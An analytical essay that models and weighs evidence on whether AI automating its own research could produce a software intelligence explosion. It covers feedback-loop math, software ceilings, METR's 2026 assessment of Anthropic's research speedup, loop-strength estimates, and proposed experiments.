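Ord finds a related limit in what he calls the generation time, the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop. He compares the loop to a microphone near a loudspeaker. If they are 30 meters apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the feedback howl gets louder in steps of that length. AI's feedback loops have much longer steps, from seconds when an AI rewrites the program that manages its own work, to months for better pretraining and decades for a new way of printing chips.

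The Jones equation has no steps. It treats each tiny improvement as feeding back into research at once, and this can produce a singularity that disappears when improvements arrive in cycles. Take the equation dA/dt = A², starting from A = 1. It reaches infinity at time 1. Now let the same improvement arrive only at the end of each cycle, with every cycle lasting one unit of time:

A(next) = A + A²

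The values are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. They grow far faster than exponentially, but A is finite at every date because only a finite number of cycles have ended by then and each added a finite amount. Ord shows that A stays finite under any rule of this kind, however steep.

A singularity becomes possible again if the cycles get shorter. If they last 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, infinitely many cycles fit into two units of time, and a singularity then requires only that each cycle add a fixed amount.

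| Completed cycles | Fixed cycles, adding A²: time and level | Halving cycles, adding 1: time and level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, level 2 | 1, level 2 |
| 2 | 2, level 6 | 1.5, level 3 |
| 3 | 3, level 42 | 1.75, level 4 |
| 4 | 4, level 1,806 | 1.875, level 5 |
| 5 | 5, level 3.3 million | 1.94, level 6 |
| Infinitely many | never | 2, infinite |

After five cycles the process on the right looks feeble, yet it is the one that reaches infinity.

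Infinitely many cycles fit into a finite time only if the cycles shrink quickly enough. If they last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their length approaches zero, but their total length still grows without limit, although it takes more than 12,000 cycles to reach 10. The roboticist Hans Moravec found this threshold in a model of computers that design their successors. There is no singularity if the nth generation works n times as fast as the first, but if it works n² times as fast, infinitely many generations fit into about 1.6 times the length of the first.

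Ord turns this into a theorem. Let T_n be the length of the nth cycle and ΔA_n the capability gained in it. A singularity occurs if and only if two conditions hold:

Zeno condition: T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite

Boundlessness condition: ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit

Ord's Zeno condition, named after Zeno's paradoxes about infinitely many steps, is that an endless series of cycles takes a finite time. Without it, only finitely many cycles fit before any given date. The boundlessness condition is that capability eventually passes every level, rather than staying below some ceiling even after infinitely many cycles. Easily meeting one condition can't make up for failing the other, so an AI that multiplied its capability a billionfold in every cycle would still not produce a singularity if each cycle took a week.

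Ord doubts that cycles can become arbitrarily short, so he concludes that true singularities are harder to achieve than the usual models imply. The effect on takeoff speed is a separate question. In one version of the earlier loop with r = 1.25, the first doubling takes a month, each cycle doubles efficiency, and no cycle can take less than half a month.

| | No minimum length | Minimum of half a month |
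|---|---|---|
| Ten doublings | 5.8 months | 6.4 months |
| Twenty doublings | 7.2 months | 11.4 months |
| Infinitely many | 7.7 months | never |

The minimum cycle length removes the singularity but delays the first thousandfold gain by less than three weeks. In the path Ord thinks most likely, growth speeds up as automation shortens the cycles, settles into a very fast exponential once they can't get shorter, then levels off as AI nears some ceiling.

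The two conditions in Ord's theorem concern the whole future course of the loop, so measuring whether progress speeds up or slows down over a few cycles cannot settle whether a singularity is coming. Ord still counts such measurements as some evidence, but he would also ask how far and how quickly developers can cut the generation time.

### Retraining models from scratch

The most obvious slow step is training new models. A leading model takes about three months to train. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that retraining would slow an acceleration without stopping it.

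The argument starts from a rough estimate that, once AI does all the research, software must double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles, though the true number could be as low as two or higher than ten. To double the pace of the whole cycle, a company must also train each new model in half the time. It can use one doubling of training efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the computing, instead of a better model with the same computing. The pace then doubles after six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20 percent longer. The delay is proportionally much larger in an extreme scenario where one doubling would have been enough, because the company then needs two.

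This works only if half the computing takes half the time. If much of a training run consists of steps that must run one after another, the run may not get that much shorter, and Forethought accepts that retraining could then slow an explosion much more.

A simple simulation in the same note gives a larger delay. It starts with AI research already automated and software progress about ten times as fast as before. The table shows how many months the model takes to reach infinity.

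| Doublings of software before the pace doubles | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

In the simulation, retraining makes the explosion take two to three and a half times as long. The 20 percent estimate assumes that companies gradually shorten their training runs as progress speeds up, while the simulation assumes that fast progress arrives suddenly, when runs are still long. Retraining therefore delays the explosion more when automation arrives more abruptly.

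I would treat these delays as rough because two features of the simulation affect them in opposite directions. Retraining uses half the computing power that would otherwise go to research, so part of the delay comes from doing less research rather than from waiting. But each round of training builds on earlier training, so no model in the simulation starts from scratch.

Companies could avoid some of the wait for retraining by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, or by making it cheaper to run. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* mentions such workarounds but finds no direct evidence of how much they can help, or of how much slow processes limit AI progress. If the workarounds help little, the time retraining takes makes an explosion within weeks very unlikely, but it is a much weaker reason to rule out one that takes a year or two.

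### How much room software has left

Software can't be expected to improve forever, since no program will ever give a pocket calculator the abilities of a human expert. Davidson and Houlden represent this limit by reducing r by the same amount with each doubling of software, until r reaches zero at the ceiling and progress stops.

Progress therefore starts to slow well before the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, their central estimate, it falls below 1 after a sixth of the doublings. If it starts at 3.6, the top of their range, progress keeps accelerating for 72 percent of the doublings.

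They place the ceiling between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above the first AI that can fully automate AI research. Their estimate starts from the human brain, which performs roughly 10^24 calculations while learning over a lifetime. They assume that training the first such AI takes 10,000 times as many, or 10^28, though this figure could be 100 times too high or too low. They then list ways AI could learn more efficiently than people do.

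| Source of possible gains | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Matching the efficiency of human learning | 100 to 1,000,000-fold |
| Learning from more data than a human life provides | 10 to 100,000-fold |
| Spending less of the learning on irrelevant material | 3 to 10-fold |
| Better explanations and examples | 3 to 300-fold |
| Escaping the physical constraints on brains | 3 to 100-fold |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10-fold |
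| Better basic learning algorithms | 3 to 30-fold |
| Better communication than human language allows | 3 to 10-fold |

The second row is based on a comparison between the brain and language models. The brain has perhaps 10^14 synapses, the connections between its cells, but receives about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, at one per second. A well-known rule for training language models efficiently is to use about 20 pieces of data per parameter. If the rule applied to brains, a smaller network trained on much more data could match a brain's performance with less than a ten-thousandth of the computing. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that brains may follow a quite different rule.

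Multiplying the gains beyond human learning gives 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. They cut the upper figure to 10 because some of the gains may overlap. This ten-thousandfold reduction rests on judgment alone, which shows how loose the estimate is. Even their lowest total, a millionfold, is well above the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for language models from 2012 to 2023.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) puts the limit on software gains at about 12 orders of magnitude. This is hardly independent support, because the paper takes its figure for gains beyond human learning from Davidson and Houlden. It also estimates that better chips could add about 6 orders of magnitude, and that making more of them with solar power on Earth could add another 5. AI could therefore keep improving after software reached its ceiling, although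 the hardware gains would take much longer to achieve.

The height of the ceiling has little effect on how an explosion begins. The next table applies Davidson and Houlden's rule with r starting at 1.2 and their median duplication penalty after a discount for fixed computing. They assume software doubled every three months before automation. Automation makes progress 8 times as fast, so the first doubling takes about 11 days. The distances to the ceiling are invented.

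| Distance to the ceiling | Time for the first ten doublings | Doublings completed in one year | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 doublings | 112 days | 17 | about a millionfold |
| 40 doublings | 104 days | 24 | about a trillionfold |
| No ceiling | 98 days | infinitely many, after 11 months | unlimited |

Doubling the distance to the ceiling shortens the first ten doublings by only eight days, but it makes the largest possible gain a million times as big. Raising the initial speed-up from 8-fold to 16-fold would make everything happen in half the time but leave the largest gain unchanged.

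Davidson and Houlden ran many simulations, varying the initial speed-up (from 2-fold to 32-fold), r, the duplication penalty and the distance to the ceiling. They kept computing power fixed and measured the results in years of overall AI progress at recent rates. They attribute half of that progress to software, so three years of AI progress requires six years' worth of software progress.

| Amount of AI progress | Within one year | Within four months |
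|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

Adding retraining to the model changes these figures by no more than two percentage points. If AI's contribution instead builds up gradually over five years, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32 percent. Davidson and Houlden think that is probably because this version also assumes higher returns and a more distant ceiling. They consider thirty years of progress in one year unachievable without a major change in how AI works, because it would take about 30 orders of magnitude of improvement.

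They have little confidence in the exact numbers and are especially uncertain about the ceiling. Returns might fall much sooner than their rule assumes, for instance if many of the possible gains require enormous experiments, or they might not fall much until software is within a factor of ten of the ceiling. Ord lists several lower ceilings that could stop an explosion early, including the limits of neural networks as a method, missing training data and weaknesses in the AI that starts the process.

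The lowest ceiling in any of the simulations allows a millionfold gain. Davidson and Houlden count each tenfold gain as a year of AI progress, so if software had room for only a thousandfold gain, an explosion on fixed hardware could deliver at most three years' worth of progress, though it could still do so within a few months.

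## How strong the feedback inside AI companies is so far

The simulations above begin when AI has taken over all AI research, which no company has achieved yet. But companies have automated part of their research, and in the second half of 2026 they and outside evaluators published figures on the resulting speedup. This evidence comes from the process that self-improvement models describe, so it doesn't rely on analogies with chess programs or computer chips. Its weakness is that companies produce most of the figures and keep the most informative ones secret.

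### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough attempt to measure this feedback is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR evaluators spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, doing the work of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

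METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times. The main public evidence for the speedup is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

| Calculation | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
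|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analyzing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later speed-up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

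The estimate also depends on models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and no other change of pace. That interpretation is much harder to defend when the internal models are included.

A doubled pace is not in itself evidence of feedback. Epoch AI found that progress on the ECI had already sped up by 90 percent in April 2024, when AI did very little AI research. That was roughly when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Whether the new acceleration is evidence of feedback therefore depends on what caused it, and there is much less public evidence about that.

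Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the current acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of it, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers." It also redacted the reasons for the 80 percent figure. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

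The same problem affects METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding contradicts the critics more directly than the doubling does, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it, so outsiders can only rely on METR's judgment. That judgment deserves some weight because METR had no financial stake in the answer and its staff had not expected a large acceleration.

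Public models are a partial check. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the abilities most useful for AI research were rising fast in those models too, and were getting harder to measure. Most of METR's evidence about Anthropic concerns tasks with clear answers, so it is compatible with the narrow acceleration described earlier.

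### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI." Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold is met only if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research. The cause must also plausibly be AI doing the research.

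In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. A private version was less definite. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that its central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but still called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

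In early November, Anthropic told investors that it might be about to meet the threshold, and on November 10 it said in an amended filing that it had. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The announcement is therefore partly a forecast by people with unusually good data, and it does not independently confirm the doubling.

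### What share of the work AI does

Anthropic estimated in September that Claude had led 26 percent of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised the work Claude led, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

Claude's share of the work is a poor measure of how much it speeds up research. If Claude had instantly done the 26 percent of the work it led and people had done the rest at their old pace, Anthropic would have moved only 35 percent faster. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, or smaller, because Claude's part takes time and people have to check it. The share's rapid increase is more striking than its level. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that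 year. Critics who stress weak links would dispute its assumption that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the work Claude has already taken over.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) compares its agents' running time with human working time. Before June, agents ran for fewer hours in total than the research staff worked. By mid-August, they were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

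In a November follow-up, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23 percent in March. Success varied widely by task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, gives rates of 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models.

These percentages cover only the tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, presumably ones they thought agents could handle, so they do not show that agents can do 46 percent of research. The choice of tasks can also hide progress, since researchers hand over harder work as agents improve. In the September data, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI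 says people still set priorities and decide which results to pursue.

Cunningham and colleagues cite one measurement of judgment, an Anthropic comparison of Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for the 2025 models. If this result holds across many kinds of decisions, it weakens the argument that choosing what to try will remain a human task. But Cunningham and colleagues also cite low success rates on complex debugging, even for models that beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on optimization problems.

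### Why code and self-reports overstate the gains

Anthropic reported that its engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though research almost certainly did not speed up that much.

Suppose an engineer spends half the week writing code and the other half deciding what to build, reviewing code and interpreting results. If every piece of code needs its share of that other work, the engineer can at most double the amount of finished code, even if AI writes code instantly. An eightfold rise would require coding to have taken seven-eighths of the week. Otherwise, much of the new code must need less thought, or be code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. In a discussion of Thomas Kwa's analysis of the eightfold figure, one participant describes a company that tests more product ideas but finds good ones about as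 often as before. Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree about how to model this, so even full-time researchers on the question have no agreed way to convert lines of code into research progress.

The number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but this is similarly hard to interpret because the company's computing power had also grown a lot. OpenAI warns that as agents take over some tasks, the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and limit the overall pace.

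Asking researchers how much faster they work avoids counting useless code but depends on their guesses about how long the work would have taken without AI. Such guesses vary widely. In a METR survey of technical workers in early 2026, people reported productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic's staff reported about 4 times in the spring and, informally, about 12 times by the autumn. People can also think AI is speeding them up when it is slowing them down, as experienced programmers did in a 2025 METR trial. METR (2026) gave little weight to a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, partly because METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also cited the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and the framing of its questions.

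Even an accurate self-report would measure how much faster an engineer works, not how much faster research progresses. An engineer who works four times as fast does not make research four times as fast if experiments take as long as before.

### The 15 percent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues combine figures of this kind into a test of whether the feedback could sustain itself. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

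r × u × s > 1

- r is the returns to software research, as before.
- u is how much research effort rises, in proportion, when AI gains one ECI point.
- s is how strongly the ECI responds to software efficiency. They estimate it at 6.5, so a 1 percent gain in efficiency raises the ECI by 0.065 points.

They set r at 1 because software efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year. The chain then runs as follows:

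1. Software efficiency rises by 1 percent.
2. The ECI rises by 0.065 points.
3. If each point adds 15 percent to research effort, effort rises by about 1 percent.
4. With r at 1, that is just enough extra effort to offset the added difficulty, so growth neither slows down nor speeds up.

So u has to exceed about 15 percent per point. (Compounded point by point, the figure is nearer 17 percent.)

The estimate of the actual value compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, which scores 16 points higher. It assumes that AI gave engineers no clear speed-up at the start of that period and a fourfold one at the end, as Anthropic's staff reported in the spring. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. Research effort would have had to rise about twelvefold over the same 16 points to reach the threshold.

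The product r × u × s can be called the strength of the loop, with 1 as the threshold. The fourfold figure gives a strength of 0.56.

The 9 percent figure is probably too high for the period as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold speed-up is very likely an overestimate. It also applies to engineers' work, while research effort includes computing for experiments as well. If labor and computing matter equally, a fourfold gain in labor is only a twofold gain in effort, or about 4 percent per point. Some of the gain came from running far more agents rather than better ones. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute going to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

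The threshold is also uncertain and could be higher or lower. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the highest estimate in the earlier comparison, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to roughly 7 percent, below the 9 percent estimate. The value of 6.5 comes from how ECI scores rise with training compute, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. Gundlach and colleagues' work on scale dependence casts doubt on that assumption.

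A rough check suggests that 6.5 may be somewhat high. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year and efficiency about threefold. At that value, the two together should have raised the ECI by 16 to 18 points a year, but Epoch AI measured 14. Lowering the value to match the measurement would put the threshold at about 19 percent.

The calculation also averages over 15 months, so it could hide a large increase in the loop's strength by the end of that period. Cunningham and colleagues think u is rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If each of the first eight points had added 3 percent to research effort and each of the last eight 15 percent, the total would still be about fourfold, but the loop would already have reached the threshold. Their conclusion that the feedback was not yet self-sustaining is therefore a reasonable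 best guess, but they could not have told from their data whether the loop had recently crossed the threshold.

### Naam's case that the loop is much too weak

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam reached a more skeptical conclusion less than two weeks later. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) argues that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Naam uses the model that Cunningham and colleagues had just published, in which a loop that weak has a strength of 0.1 to 0.2.

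The 9 percent estimate is more than half the threshold, but Naam's range implies a much lower figure. With r at 1 and s at 6.5, each ECI point would add only 1.5 to 3 percent to research effort. Over the 16 points, AI would have raised research effort by about 30 to 60 percent, rather than fourfold as the 9 percent estimate implies.

The table shows how the loop's strength depends on the reported gain and r. The second value of r is close to Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models.

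| Gain in research effort over 16 ECI points | Strength if r = 1 | Strength if r = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold (low end of METR's survey of technical workers) | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| 2-fold (high end of that survey) | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| 4-fold (Anthropic's staff in the spring) | 0.56 | 1.07 |

Naam's range requires the gain to be near the bottom of what people report. It could be that low, since the reports are unreliable and much of research consists of waiting for experiments. But this is a pessimistic assumption. With the gain reported by Anthropic's staff and the higher value of r, the same model puts the feedback loop just above the threshold.

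Naam supports his figure by arguing that real research is harder than benchmarks, even though AI is already superhuman at narrow tasks. He adds that keeping up the pace of progress has taken exponentially more resources, so companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down, and that he saw no sign of runaway acceleration. He still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology, and he acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it. The economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay, is agnostic about the argument. He doubts that it matters much in practice, because he expects AI to be strongly superhuman in most respects soon even without an intelligence explosion.

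Naam measures AI with the ECI, but his result for the loop's strength does not depend on that choice. If Epoch AI doubled every score, a given gain in efficiency would produce twice as many points, but each point would add half as much to research effort. The loop's strength is the product of the two, so it would stay the same. Cunningham and colleagues make this point about their own calculation.

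The objection is stronger against the claim that progress has not accelerated, because a steady rise on the ECI corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon.

For this question, though, the ECI is the more sensible axis. It has risen roughly in proportion to the logarithm of computing power, so exponential growth in efficiency and computing appears as a straight line. A self-sustaining acceleration would bend that line upwards, so Naam was right to look for a bend. The data were a more serious weakness, because in September the public could see only the models that companies had released.

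### The calculations after November

Six weeks after Naam's essay, ECI scores were visibly rising faster. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June. At 14 points a year, the best score would have reached about 168 in early November. Instead, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it a week later.

| Period | Rise in the best public score | Points per year | Compared with the earlier trend |
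|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 to November 2026 | 150.3 to 174 | 22 | 1.6 times |
| June to November 2026 | 162.5 to 174 | 27 | 2 times |

The second row covers only five months and starts from a score with an error of about 3 points in either direction, so its pace is very uncertain. The first row's pace is more reliable and lies between METR's two figures, 1.4 for all developers and 1.9 for Anthropic. Because two companies reached almost the same score, the acceleration is probably not just a quirk of how Anthropic tests its models. Naam's statement that there was no sign of acceleration is out of date, although progress could still settle at a new steady pace, as it did after the 2024 acceleration.

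A faster pace does not show that the loop has passed the threshold, because even a weak loop speeds up progress while staff and computing keep growing. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, if those inputs grow at their old rates and the loop has a constant strength k below 1, overall progress eventually settles at

1/(1 − k)

times the pace it would have had without the loop. AI adds to research effort, the extra progress improves the AI, and the successive gains add up to a finite total.

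| Strength of the loop | Eventual pace, compared with no loop |
|---|---|
| 0.1 (Naam, low end) | 1.1 times |
| 0.2 (Naam, high end) | 1.25 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.56 (fourfold gain over 16 points) | 2.3 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |
| 1 or more | keeps accelerating |

If AI doubles the pace, the feedback loop has about half the necessary strength. If AI caused only 80 percent of a 1.9-fold acceleration, the loop has about 0.4 of the necessary strength, and if it caused 80 percent of the 1.4-fold figure for all developers, about 0.24. METR's findings therefore fit the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues fairly well. They also suggest that Naam's range is too low, though its high end isn't far from the lowest of these estimates.

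This comparison cannot show that the loop is below the threshold, because it is valid only if the pace has settled. With a loop strength of 1.2, the pace would also double at some point and then keep rising. The current pace could also be misleadingly high, because research effort jumps when companies suddenly adopt useful agents, and part of the resulting burst fades as the easier improvements run out.

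Cotra's analysis of METR's report gives some idea of how large that burst could be. It works backwards from the doubled pace to how much faster researchers must be working:

1. Progress comes from better software and more training compute. If only software sped up, software progress must be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times because the cause and size of the speed-up are uncertain.
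2. Software progress depends on both labor and experimental compute. If they matter equally and compute hasn't grown faster than usual, labor must have increased by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up easy ideas faster, so maintaining it takes still more labor, perhaps 10 times as much as without AI.

The result is close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff report informally. The agreement provides only modest support because both numbers are very rough and the second step depends on the unmeasured trade-off between labor and compute.

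Cotra thinks the gains could compound extremely fast, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But the same numbers give a weak feedback loop in Cunningham and colleagues' formula. If labor and compute matter equally, ten times the labor yields only about three times the research effort. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 32 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so if it is typical of what Anthropic's researchers now use, each point added less than 4 percent to research effort. With r at 1, the strength of the loop is about 0.23, which would sustain a pace only 1.3 times the old one. On this reading, most of the current acceleration would fade if each further point of AI capability added no more to research than past points did.

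The most important assumption here is that later points add more, and the self-reports do not support it. The first 16 points took the reported speed-up from nothing to fourfold. The next 16 only tripled it, to twelvefold, so the gain per point fell from about 9 percent to 7. But these are informal estimates by different people at different times, and neither survey was designed for the comparison, so errors in the estimates could easily hide a rise from 9 percent to 15.

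## Observations and experiments that would separate the two views

Critics and proponents of a software intelligence explosion agree about much of what has happened so far. They disagree about what would happen if a company stopped hiring researchers and buying chips and let AI carry on the research, which no company has tried.

| What to observe, with staff and compute fixed | If the critics are right | If the proponents are right |
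|---|---|---|
| Time for each doubling of software efficiency | Gets longer, perhaps after a burst | Gets shorter for many doublings in a row |
| Progress after AI has made the easy improvements | Slows to a trickle | Continues, because each new model finds improvements the last one missed |
| Adding AI researchers without adding experiments | Soon stops helping | Keeps helping |
| Improvements found in small models | Often shrink or vanish in large ones | Mostly carry over |
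| Ability at broader tasks | Stays well behind coding and mathematics | Catches up, perhaps after a delay |

The first row is the most direct test of a self-sustaining acceleration, but it takes several doublings. In the earlier examples, the first doubling takes a month whether r is 0.8 or 1.25, but the fifth takes two months at r = 0.8 and about 17 days at r = 1.25. Even crude measurements would be enough to detect that difference. But at the old pace of one doubling every eight months, five doublings take more than three years, and no company would stop expanding for that long while its rivals kept growing. In a shorter test, a temporary rise could look like an explosion.

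### One speed-up, several possible causes

Staff, compute and the use of AI have grown together. Faster progress may therefore come from the extra staff and compute, from a one-time gain from automation, or from feedback in which better AI speeds up further AI research.

Suppose a company doubles its software efficiency twice in one year and three times in the next, and every two doublings make research twice as hard. For simplicity, effort and difficulty change only at the start of each year. With its old research effort, the company would have managed only one doubling in the second year, so its effort must have tripled. At the start of the second year, it tripled its staff and computers and began using much better AI. The table shows how many doublings to expect in the third year, depending on where the extra effort came from.

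| Source of the extra effort in the second year | Third year, staff and computers fixed | Third year, staff and computers triple again |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and computers only | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| A one-time gain from automation | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Feedback from better AI | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Half staff and computers, half feedback | 2.4 | 4.2 |

All four explanations fit the first two years exactly. Stopping the expansion would reveal strong feedback, but it would not distinguish the effect of more staff and computers from a one-time automation gain. Separating those two effects would require some teams to keep growing while others stayed the same size.

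The last row is probably the most realistic. Feedback accounts for half of the extra effort, yet progress slows from 3 doublings to 2.4 once staff and computers stop growing. If the company keeps expanding, it records 2, 3 and then 4.2 doublings, which looks just like the start of an explosion.

Inputs can also shift within a fixed budget. For example, OpenAI's launch announcement *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reported that coding agents' share of the company's research compute grew 100-fold in six months. OpenAI didn't give the starting share, but it must have been below 1 percent. The announcement also reported that the company's agents were processing about 22 times as much text.

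The missing number matters a lot when inputs are weighted by their share of spending, as Cunningham and colleagues do. The 100-fold rise added only about 2 percent to research effort if coding agents went from 0.01 to 1 percent of spending, but about 26 percent in half a year if they went from 0.1 to 10 percent. Both figures use the average of the starting and final shares. An analyst who counted only staff and experiments would attribute that 26 percent to better returns on research.

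It is also unclear whether this shift is an input or feedback. OpenAI may have run more agents because the agents had improved, or because it had been slow to adopt them and was catching up. A rise this large cannot happen again, because a share already above 1 percent can't grow another 100-fold. OpenAI cautions that such adoption metrics "do not measure research progress on their own."

The arrival of reasoning models caused a similar problem. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that on three of four measures, the best fit was a one-off jump for reasoning models followed by a trend two to three times as fast. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. Within the same few months, companies started using more reinforcement learning and inference compute, and models began writing out their reasoning, so the data could not separate the effects of these changes.

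### Changing labor and compute separately

Ho and Whitfill propose assigning compute budgets to researchers at random and comparing how much software progress they make. Companies presumably give more compute to their most promising teams, so a comparison without randomization would attribute to compute some of the progress that came from the teams' talent. Cunningham and colleagues propose randomizing labor as well, which would be expensive. Their cheaper options are to use AI labor in place of human labor, or to rely on the survey of research managers mentioned earlier.

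The survey is cheap, but it would probably fail to measure σ, the ease with which labor can replace compute. The table shows how many times as fast research would go under the earlier formula for research effort, with labor and compute weighted equally and no duplication penalty.

| σ | Twice the researchers | Twice the compute | Both doubled | 100 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 2 | 2 |
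| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 2 | 30 |

A manager would have to distinguish a 33 percent speed-up from a 46 percent one, and a guess about a hypothetical team can't be expected to be that precise. The answers differ clearly only for a hundredfold increase, which no manager has experienced. An experiment with AI labor can expand the workforce a hundredfold, which makes it better suited to the question than an experiment with people, and it is also cheaper.

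If a hundredfold increase in AI labor achieved little, the cause might be a shortage of experiments or of good ideas. Repeating the test with more compute would help show which. If progress then sped up, experiments were the limit, and if it didn't, the agents had probably run out of useful things to try.

Randomized budgets could mislead in other ways. Teams in the same company share discoveries, so the teams with less compute would benefit from what the others found, and the experiment would understate the value of compute. A trial lasting a few weeks would miss later adjustments, such as researchers learning to work with smaller experiments. Ho and Whitfill concede that very few organizations could afford to test ideas in the largest training runs, where critics expect compute to matter most.

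A little evidence comes from small models. The two NanoGPT contributors METR interviewed had each spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on compute across all their records, and one said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." This counts against a compute bottleneck in a contest where a full training run takes under two minutes, but not in research where a run takes weeks.

### Adding more agents to one problem

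Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem, such as NanoGPT, for a fixed period. The point at which extra agents mostly repeat one another's work would show how much research can happen in parallel. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly that limit rises.

The main obstacle is that larger groups get further, and the problem gets harder as they do. A group of 100 might gain less per agent than a group of 10 because its members duplicate work, or because they have already used up the easy improvements. One solution is to compare how long different groups take to reach the same result, since the problem is equally hard for all of them up to that point.

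*Agensh* (2026) reports a test that permits this comparison, although its agents were reproducing existing software instead of doing AI research. On pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats, the researchers checked progress every half hour or so:

- Eight agents first passed 30 percent of the tests at the 90-minute check.
- Thirty-two agents did so at 60 minutes.
- A group of 128 agents did so at 30 minutes.

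Sixteen times as many agents therefore took about a third of the time, which implies a λ of roughly 0.4. The checks were too far apart for a precise figure.

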